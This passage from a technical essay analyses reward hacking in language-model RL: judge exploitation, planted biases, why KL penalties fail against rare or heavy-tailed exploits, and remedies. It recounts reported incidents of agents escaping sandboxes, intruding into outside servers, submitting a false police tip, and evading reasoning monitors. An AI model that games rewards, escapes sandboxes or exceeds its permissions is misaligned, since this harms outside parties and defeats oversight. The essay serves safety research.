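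Some new credits would be mistaken even if the policy learned nothing, because answers and verdicts vary between checkpoints. The rise in mistaken credits under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their level. Medical runs using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so a larger policy didn't avoid the problem. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. Each combination had only one training run, but the pattern held across the two benchmarks and three model sizes.

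Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 mistaken credits by type. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29%, it accepted a related point instead of the one required. These proportions barely changed during training. The policy triggered the judge's existing kinds of mistake more often, and there is no sign that it began to trigger stranger or more extreme ones.

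These runs had a KL coefficient of 0.01, which looks strong enough to limit small exploits. Their rubrics average about 26 criteria, so misleading the judge about one criterion typically adds about 0.04 to the reward. If the penalty counts the divergence of the whole answer, then under the takeover condition such an exploit can become the majority behaviour only if its base rate is above about 2%. But if the rewards in a GRPO group have a standard deviation of 0.1, standardising them multiplies the exploit's gain by ten relative to the penalty, and the required base rate falls to about 10⁻¹⁷.

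### Errors in the rubric itself

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer, because the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when it didn't.

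The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long. On a seven-point scale, they gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness. This fits the rubrics, in which 90% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something. In the comparison without a rubric, the panel was told to score conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors, so the size of the preference partly reflects those instructions, but a longer answer with more false claims is still a poor result for medical advice.

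Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, looked for large errors without training a policy. They wrote tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why the evidence falls short. One model wrote a rubric for each task, and a second model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. A third model scored this answer and an honest one. They counted a rubric as exploited if the designed answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a further check found that the designed answer broke the rules for an honest answer.

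One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of Covid-19. The evidence included no trials of preventing infection and gave no such probability, but an answer of 0.0% earned full credit on one rubric criterion, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. That answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% to 26%, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a correct list of permitted and forbidden claims had no exploits on those 45 tasks. The rates also depend heavily on which model checks for violations. Changing only the checker moved the rate from 33% to 76% on one set of 45 rubrics and answers.

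Qin and colleagues' results show that a single answer can produce an error close to the maximum, without a gradual path to it. They don't show how rare such answers are under a reference policy, so we can't compare the size of the errors with their log rarity. The attacking model had read the rubric, whereas a policy in training normally sees only the prompt.

### One answer for every prompt

A policy that can't see the rubric can still learn what rubrics usually contain. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, so one habit can earn credit on all of them. Exploits spread under the same condition in the multiplication experiments by Li and colleagues.

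Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

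When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it gave credit that the stronger judge denied on 43% of the science criteria, while the reverse happened on only 0.1%. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

Yang and colleagues tried to make such templates less dependable by ignoring randomly chosen criteria at each step. They averaged the stronger judge's scores over steps 400 to 600.

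| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% ignored | About 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping near-duplicate criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the best scores reached during training hardly changed, and the method slowed the decline without preventing it. Even with half the criteria ignored, the 8-billion-parameter model's science score fell 16 points from its peak. Nearly all the settings had a single run, so the small differences in medicine could be chance, but the improvement in science appears at every model size.

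The extreme version of a template is an answer that would win top marks on almost any task. It either fools the judge or doesn't, so it is a pass-or-fail exploit even though the scale is graded. Its advantage Δ is the difference between top marks and what the policy could otherwise earn. If Δ is 0.5, the takeover condition at β = 0.01 requires a base rate of only about 2 × 10⁻²². If the policy already earns 0.95, Δ is 0.05 and the required base rate is 0.7%. A KL penalty is therefore weakest against this exploit on tasks where the policy does badly.

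### Planted biases

The experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* came close to this case, but with a smaller reward to be gained. The paper describes a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. The bias depends on features of the answer that are unrelated to its quality, so a policy can learn to produce them. The policy has no control over the noise.

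The three parts are hard to separate in real training, so the researchers planted a known bias. One judge graded each answer in the ordinary way, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task with four features, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

They defined the onset of exploitation as the point when the average bonus had passed one threshold and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had passed another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. If the feature spreads quickly, all 12 give nearly the same onset.

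| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | Health questions | 68 | 68–79 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 91–95 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 115–161 |
| Rigid format | Following instructions | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 478–492 |

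The model started exploiting a planted bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. Self-praise usually accompanied worse answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting the bonus for it, but that bonus then did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Catastrophic Goodhart would have left the score at about 42.8, where it was before training.

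A larger bonus made exploitation begin earlier, but had less effect on how fast it spread. When the bonus rewarded particular words in health answers, raising it from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The words' frequency then took 29 steps to rise from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus, and 20 steps with the largest. The rigid format's frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The researchers attribute this slow growth to the format's difficulty, because the model managed it only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

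GRPO standardises rewards, which may also explain why a larger bonus had so little effect on the speed. While the feature is rare, most of the variation in reward comes from the ordinary grades, so a larger bonus produces a larger standardised reward. Once the feature is common, the bonus causes much of the variation, so dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the effect of its size.

### Drift, capture or a heavy tail

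The planted words look like sudden capture because they take over within about 20 steps after a long quiet period. This pattern doesn't require large or heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a single adjustable number controls how often a feature appears, and the feature's bonus is the only source of reward differences between attempts. Under GRPO with very large groups, raising the feature's frequency from 0.1% to 1% then takes about four times as long as raising it from 10% to 90%. With small groups, the early phase is even slower because most groups contain no example of the feature. A developer watching the average reward would notice only the fast part.

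The runs with natural judge weaknesses look more like drift, because the share of mistaken credits grew over hundreds of steps and the kinds of mistake stayed the same. But the drift could consist of many small captures. If a policy learns one habit at step 100 and another at step 150, each may spread quickly while the average over thousands of criteria rises smoothly. Tracking individual habits, as the planted-bias experiments did, would distinguish gradual drift from a series of small captures.

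Neither pattern resembles the policies in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem, where huge errors occur in only a tiny fraction of attempts. In the 8-billion-parameter science run without dropout, the training judge scored answers an average of 0.37 higher than the stronger judge did between steps 400 and 600. Since no score can be more than 1 too high, at least 30% of the answers must have been overrated by more than 0.1. A developer with a better judge could have seen this overrating in a few dozen answers.

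## Can the harm be heavy-tailed when the reward is capped?

In the test-suite and rubric examples, the error was at most 1 because the worst attempts were worth nothing. The error can be larger when an attempt does harm, because its true value V is then negative. Suppose a fourth agent can't repair the date function, so it breaks into the developers' server to look for the fix, deletes customer records in the process and pastes in the code it finds. The hidden tests pass, so U is 1. If losing the records is as bad as 1,000 genuine fixes are good, V is −1,000 and the error X is 1,001.

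### Damage that the tests ignore

Let the harm L be the damage an attempt does outside its task, measured in genuine fixes. The true utility is the value of the work minus L. Since U and the value of the work both lie between 0 and 1, X never differs from L by more than 1, so X is heavy-tailed if L is, even though U is capped.

In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues mention that the reward U can be light-tailed while the error X and the utility V are both heavy-tailed, but they call this unusual and don't expect it in practice. That is reasonable for a learned reward model, where huge errors would have to cancel equally huge differences in utility. With a test suite, the cancellation is automatic because the suite examines only the repository. Each unit of damage elsewhere lowers V by one and raises X by one, so U stays the same. When a reward is capped and ignores side effects, its light tail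 is therefore not evidence that the error is light-tailed, and the tail of the harm can't be estimated from any amount of reward data.

There is a plausible reason for harm to be heavy-tailed, which is that access compounds. A password on one machine may open ten others. Suppose each further step succeeds with probability r and multiplies the harm by m. The chance of harm above x then falls roughly like 1/x^α, with

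α = ln(1/r) / ln(m).

If one step in 100 succeeds and each success multiplies the harm by 10, α is 2, which gives the same Pareto tail as in the earlier examples. If each step instead adds a fixed amount of harm, the tail is exponential. Harm also has a maximum, because the number of computers to break into is finite, but that maximum is very high.

### What a small KL divergence allows

Theorem 3 assumes a heavy-tailed reward, so it doesn't guarantee high-reward policies when the reward is capped. Making a successful exploit more harmful also doesn't increase the reward, because the tests give a reward of 1 whether the agent deletes a million records or none.

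But Theorem 1 holds for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, including a distribution of harm. It follows, though Kwa and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, that limiting the KL divergence doesn't bound expected harm. No matter how small the limit is, some distribution within it has an expected harm as large as one likes.

Suppose the reference policy escapes its sandbox in one attempt in 10,000, and the harm from an escape exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. The average harm is then 2 per escape and 0.0002 per attempt.

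| Policy | KL divergence | Average harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Does harm above 1,000 in one attempt in 1,000 | 0.015 nats | 2 |
| Does harm above 1,000,000 in one attempt in a million | 0.000022 nats | 2 |
| Does harm above 1,000,000 in one attempt in 10,000 | 0.0027 nats | 200 |
| Escapes in every attempt | 9.2 nats | 2 |

At an average harm of 2 per attempt, the agent destroys more value than it could create by fixing every bug. If the harm per escape had an exponential tail with the same average, it would take about 0.5 nats for the agent to cause harm above 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, 33 times as much as with the heavy tail.

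These policies exist only if the agent's own choices determine how bad an escape is. Suppose instead that every escape is the same mistake, and the harm depends on whether the owner of the damaged system kept backups. The policy can then change how often it escapes but not how much harm each escape causes. With 0.015 nats it could raise its escape rate to about 0.5%, which would make the average harm 0.01 instead of 2.

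Because the reward ignores harm, it doesn't push training towards the harmful policies, but it barely pushes training away from them. A policy's penalised reward is lower than the best policy's by β times its divergence from the best policy. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 0.0027 nats lowers the penalised reward by 0.00027. For a task with a 50% pass rate, that is less than the sampling error in the pass rate measured over a million attempts.

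Training affects harm more directly by increasing the number of escapes. The best policy under a pass-or-fail reward makes harmless and harmful exploits more common without favouring either, so the worst harm grows because there are more draws from the same tail. In 10 million attempts, the reference policy would escape about 1,000 times, and the worst escape would typically do harm of around 30. If escaping is the only way to pass and the policy learns to do it every time, the worst of 10 million escapes would typically do harm of around 3,000.

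Training does select for severity if milder methods fail. On a task that no honest attempt or simple shortcut can pass, the only rewarded attempts may be drastic ones. The tests then reward the access that caused the damage, though still not the damage itself.

### Three incidents

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, about a test it had expected every model to fail. The agent had to recover a code word, without web access, from a file that the researchers had removed from the project and its history. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro gained web access anyway, read the file in a public repository and submitted the right word. The test used finished models and involved no training reward, but a checker that tested only for the right word would have given the attempt a 1. The researchers found no sign in the records that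 any model had accessed anything beyond the intended public resources, so the harm was close to zero. They also found that a malicious user could have exploited the same mechanism in several widely used server programs to reach other systems. The developers of those programs have since fixed the problem.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that reached real organisations, including US government agencies. Models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and obtained data that was available only for a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police later found the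 tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Submitting a form was one way of doing the task, so the false tip isn't an environment exploit in the sense used so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but didn't rule out forms. The fee case is closer to an exploit, because a model working on a researcher's statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and to its knowledge none involved customer data. A spam filter, which the agent didn't control, limited the harm from the police tip.

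The largest of the three incidents affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent has to find and use a software flaw to obtain a hidden string called a flag, and its score depends on the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents looked for solutions online instead, which led them out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

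A cap on the reward doesn't stop an agent that expects further steps to count toward its score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct flag. Some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the flag, and many continued the intrusion for that reason, in some cases for days. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores, and V kept falling after U had reached its maximum.

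Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved also played a large part in the incident itself. They made up 22% of the ExploitGym tasks (198 tasks), but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

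The KL calculations treat each attempt separately, but these agents shared credentials and discoveries through the message board, so one attempt could begin where another had stopped. Much of the harm came from the agents acting together, and a tail fitted to single attempts would not account for this.

### Which records could reveal a tail

Three incidents show that harm can occur under a capped score and can range from almost nothing to a serious intrusion, but they can't show how quickly harm becomes rarer as it grows. With three values, the Hill estimator can use only the top two, which gives a standard error of about 71% of the estimate. The incidents also have no common unit of harm, and they became public because somebody noticed and chose to report them. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between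 agents. That may be true, but if harm is heavy-tailed, such outliers can account for much of the total.

A useful record must also count the attempts in which nothing happened. The best example is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of cases where Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and another downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found four incidents, comprising seven runs, and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

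Even with such a count, the rate depends greatly on which attempts the denominator includes. An earlier scan covered only security tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a third figure, from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which internet access was deliberately enabled.

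| Attempts counted | Number | Runs with serious or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's broad scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Security tests in Anthropic's earlier scan | 141,000 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's runs of Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

AISI may have used a lower bar for what counts as harm, but that can't explain a difference this large. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to do outside damage. A tail estimate would have to treat different kinds of environment separately, as with the speed-ups.

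Safeguards also change the rate. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, its production setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. If a 100-fold reduction applied equally to harm of every size, and the probability of harm exceeding x fell as 1/x², the worst harm in a fixed number of attempts would typically fall only tenfold.

Missing incidents are a particular problem because the most severe ones may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic's earlier scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the case with the malicious software, which Anthropic considered the most concerning. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Outside investigators can also lack data.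 METR (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, received a more complete set of transcripts only after pointing out gaps in what it had.

The record should also include null results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations in its recent internal evaluations, but that none of this had compromised an outside system. Such a result can contribute to a tail estimate only if it is reported with the number of attempts and the number of misconfigurations that models used. The record would also need to include every minor incident, with harm measured in a common unit such as the number of outside systems compromised or the cost of repairing them.

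Waiting for enough severe incidents to estimate α is not practical. Estimating it to within about 20% takes around 25 independent incidents above the chosen threshold. At the rate in Anthropic's broad scan, collecting that many would require about 3 billion transcripts and more than 20 further attacks on real systems.

Researchers can learn more from each incident by restarting the model partway through several times and recording what it does in each rerun. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so the actual harm was less than the likely harm. In a simulated version of the malicious-software case, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Such simulations could measure the size of the harm as well as its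 frequency without damaging anything. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

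## What stops rare exploits, if a KL penalty does not?

A KL penalty can fail under both heavy-tailed and pass-or-fail rewards. A different penalty or a limit on the reward can deal with heavy tails, but stopping pass-or-fail exploits usually requires outside information about which passing attempts are correct.

### Penalising large changes in probability

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). An attempt that becomes ten million times as likely has a log ratio of only 16, so a policy that makes such attempts rarely enough incurs almost no penalty. In their paper on tail-aware bounds, Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α,

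D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln( Σ π(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^(α−1) ) / (α − 1),

where α is greater than 1. At order 2, the sum is the average of the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. As α approaches 1, the formula gives the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit, it gives the logarithm of the largest ratio.

| Change from the reference policy | KL (nats) | Order 2 (nats) | Log of largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
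| Exploit rises from 0.001% to 0.1% of attempts | 0.004 | 0.09 | 4.6 |
| Exploit rises from 0.001% to 1% | 0.06 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Exploit rises from 0.001% to 50% | 5.1 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Exploit rises from 0.001% to 100% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Rewards above 1,000 rise from one in a million to one in 100 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Rewards above 1,000,000 rise from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

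The last two rows show the Pareto policies that raise the average reward by about 20. Aiming for more extreme rewards makes the KL divergence shrink towards zero, but the order-2 divergence stays at 4.6 nats.

Under a limit on the Rényi divergence, the best policy gives an attempt a probability proportional to π₀(y) · (U(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) if its reward exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. At α = 2, an attempt that scores 1,000 points above t therefore gets 100 times the boost of one that scores 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 10, it would get e^99 times the boost. The protection against extreme rewards comes from replacing this exponential with a power law. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at t, but that only removes attempts with low rewards.

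Their theorem limits the gain in reward for tails like e^(−t^θ), which does not include Pareto tails. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, covers those if the order is high enough. For rewards that are never negative,

E_π[U] ≤ ( E_π₀[U^s] · e^(D_α) )^(1/s), with s = α/(α − 1).

Suppose rewards start at 1 and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t². The reference policy's average reward is then 2. A Rényi divergence of 1 nat at order 3 can raise that average to at most 4.9, while 1 nat of KL divergence sets no upper limit. At order 2, the bound is infinite because the average of U² is infinite. For a tail of 1/t, which hidden GPU streams could produce, no order gives a finite bound unless something else limits the reward.

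Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed, so they made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They used the scores of a larger reward model, not used in training, as a stand-in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed. With penalties of orders from 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained another small model to get high scores from a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens.

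However, the comparison is biased towards the higher orders because every run used β = 1. The Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order runs had a larger penalty for the same change in behaviour. A larger KL coefficient might have produced some of the same benefit. Both experiments also used single replies, and the method has not been tested on a large agentic training run.

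Changing the penalty makes less difference for pass-or-fail exploits. A pass-or-fail reward routinely lets a policy move all its probability to attempts with the highest possible reward, a case that Zhang and colleagues regard as rare and degenerate. If the only way to pass the hard repair is an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵, using it every time takes 11.5 nats of divergence at any order. With an order-2 penalty, the best policy uses the exploit in 0.006% of attempts at β = 0.1, compared with 18% under the KL penalty, and in every attempt at β = 0.05. Like the KL penalty, the order-2 penalty would affect an equally rare correct solution in the same way.

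### Limiting the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog version of the theorem, suggests preventing the problem by bounding the reward or by limiting how much more likely any action can become.

The bound has to apply to each attempt. If the developers bound only the average, so that raising it above 100 points gains nothing, a Pareto policy can still reach 100 with almost no divergence from the reference policy. It then gains nothing by diverging further, so true utility stays where it started. If they instead cap every attempt at 100 points, a policy that changes its behaviour in one attempt in 100,000 can raise its average by at most 0.001 points.

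Capping the reward is the only remedy for heavy tails in routine use on large agentic runs, since every pass-or-fail reward is capped. How much a cap hinders legitimate learning depends on the task. In kernel training, caps removed the incentive for the largest genuine speed-ups, though capping can also improve training by removing outliers. Exploits can still be common under a cap, as they were in the Maco-RL run.

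### Limiting each attempt's probability

The other suggestion resembles the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's attempts by proxy reward and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%, instead of searching for the highest-scoring plan. No attempt can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

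A quantilizer's cap also limits harm that the reward ignores. If no attempt becomes more than 100 times as likely, the average of any harm can't rise more than 100-fold, however heavy its tail. The reference policy that escaped its sandbox once in 10,000 attempts had an average harm of 0.0002 fixes per attempt, so a quantilizer with this cap could raise the average to 0.02 at most. A KL limit gives no such guarantee. The quantilizer's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the errors, but it is only useful if 100 times the reference policy's average harm is tolerable.

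With a cap of 100, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵ can make up at most 0.1% of attempts, and the same limit applies to a correct solution with that base rate. Developers would need a cap of 50,000 to let the correct solution reach half of attempts, but that cap would let the exploit do the same on another task. Resetting the reference policy also weakens the protection, because two rounds with a cap of 100 allow a 10,000-fold increase, enough to take the exploit to 10% of attempts.

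A cap is also hard to set for long trajectories. Capping the probability ratio of each complete trajectory at 100 limits the total KL divergence to about 4.6 nats. For an agent that writes 20,000 tokens, that is 0.00023 nats per token, so harmless changes in wording could be enough to reach the cap. Applying the same cap to each token instead would hardly restrict the agent, because even doubling the probability of each token would make a 17-token sequence more than 100,000 times as likely.

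None of the agentic recipes discussed so far has such a cap. Many of them use clipping, but it limits only single updates. Developers can get a similar limit without training by drawing 100 attempts and keeping the one with the highest reward, but this requires 100 attempts for every task.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different outcomes. A reader of the blog version cited the example of a car on a cliff road, where making a sharp turn slightly more likely can be disastrous. Preventing this would require a very strong penalty on the car's actions, which would also prevent useful changes.

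In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that a policy visits. If a coding agent's state were defined as the contents of its sandbox, tampering with the test program would incur a penalty, but rewording a comment in the agent's reasoning would not.

Kwa replied to the reader that the two approaches are complementary. Penalising occupancy measures fixes a problem with penalising actions, Kwa noted, but the penalty has the same weakness under heavy tails if it still uses KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, on theoretical grounds, the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference policy π₀. The order-2 Rényi divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so both penalise large values of π/π₀ heavily.

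Their guarantee starts from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder. A change of policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), which gives

gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r.

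The stronger the correlation, the less regularisation the policy needs. The calculation requires rewards with finite variance, so it doesn't cover a Pareto tail of 1/t².

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy until the true reward falls below the reference policy's. This sets a low standard for success. On the hard repair, a policy that always passes, but keeps the reference policy's ratio of exploits to correct solutions, produces exploits in 99.9% of attempts. By this definition it isn't reward hacking, because it finds the correct solution in 0.1% of attempts, up from the reference policy's one in 100 million.

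Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training from human feedback. In all four, it achieved a higher true reward than penalising actions did, and χ² was usually less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL was. They did not test a large coding agent, which may have to reach unfamiliar states to solve a hard task. The penalty would discourage those states as well.

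### Extreme rewards are visible, ordinary passes are not

The policies in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem are hard to spot in a random sample of transcripts, but a reader pointed out that if a few attempts earn enough reward to change the policy, developers should easily catch those rewards as outliers. Kwa agreed and revised the post to say that such policies could be "difficult", rather than "impossible", to tell apart from the reference policy.

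In the Pareto example, the policy earns about two million points once in 100,000 attempts. If developers sort a million attempts by reward, about ten such attempts will be at the top, and the developers only have to read those. This works only if they record the raw reward before any clipping or standardising. The reader also described an exception, in which a model works out how its reward is calculated and pursues an extreme reward that it never earned in training. Kwa worried more about future training methods in which people can't inspect the individual rewards.

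Sorting doesn't help with the special-cased date function, which could be anywhere among thousands of passing attempts with the same reward.

Moya and colleagues prove that more elaborate analysis of the training record can't solve this either. Their record includes every prompt, attempt, verdict, probability and gradient. The same checker could be used in two situations, one where every accepted attempt is correct and one where some are exploits. Training never uses an attempt's actual correctness, so it produces the same record in both. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise false alarms in the first situation as often as it detects exploits in the second.

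Knowing that exploits exist isn't enough to identify them. For any monitor and any accepted attempt, there is a way to label attempts as correct or incorrect that fits the record and gives the monitor at least a 50% chance of being wrong. Similarly, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct solutions, because the same record also fits labels that swap the exploits and the correct solutions, and under those labels the correction removes the correct solutions. This applies to a KL penalty and to all the alternatives above, since they use only the policy and its rewards.

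These are worst-case results over every possible meaning of "correct". A developer who reads the special-cased function can tell that it is wrong from knowing how calendars work, and a language model that monitors transcripts may also detect the error. In the proof, such knowledge counts as outside information, and remedies for pass-or-fail exploits differ mainly in how they obtain and use such information.

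### Auditing accepted attempts

Moya and colleagues get their outside information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted attempt is really correct. Adjusting the model's weights to make the audited exploits less likely can also make correct solutions less likely, because both depend on the same weights. In a test on a simple choice problem, this raw correction at first reduced both exploits and correct answers.

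The "projected" correction leaves out the part of its push that would change the acceptance rate, so training raises that rate as fast as it would without the correction. Any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct solutions. It was tested on the digit-replacement task, where the model could pass by copying a flawed hint.

| Training of the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Correct on test prompts |
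|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted attempts audited | 95.2% |
| With every accepted attempt audited | 97.2% |

In this experiment, the correction greatly improved honest learning. Partial audits probably worked so well because all the exploits were alike, so what the model learned from each audited exploit applied to the rest. The formal guarantee, however, assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy produces, that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient.

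The method would also work poorly on the hard repair. If every accepted attempt is an exploit, the direction that makes exploits less likely is the same one that lowers the acceptance rate, so the projection removes the entire correction. Developers would instead have to withhold the reward for those attempts, and the model would learn nothing from the task until it found an honest solution.

Auditing also takes a lot of work. If a training step has 25,000 attempts and the checker accepts half of them, auditing a quarter of those means about 3,100 audits per step. Only an automated auditor could keep up, and it could also have flaws. The experiment lasted 20 rounds with a very small model, and nobody has published a test of this correction on a large agentic run.

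### Attacking the checker before training

Developers can also look for flaws in the checker before any model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately awkward inputs. The program generates many kinds of wrong answers, runs the original checker and a stricter version on each, and records the answers that only the original accepts. Because it constructs these answers deliberately, it can find an exploit that the reference policy would almost never produce.

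Ray planted realistic bugs in three checkers, which then accepted 83% of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Adding one check at a time showed which repairs mattered most. The first code checker gave credit for merely printing the expected text and accepted 55% of wrong programs. Checking returned values instead lowered this to 26%, and adding hidden tests lowered it to zero, though that result covers only the generated cases.

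A simple search that used only the reward as feedback found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 runs on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls. But the search chose from a fixed set of templates that included many exploits, and a language model might produce exploits much less often.

Ray also tried the method on existing software. The answer checker math-verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones, though "wrong" here means that the answer broke Ray's stricter format rules. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The ten wrong answers account for the entire difference in acceptance rate, 40% instead of 50%, which Ray presents as a drawback of strictness. The stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so in training it might reject correct work in an unusual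 format.

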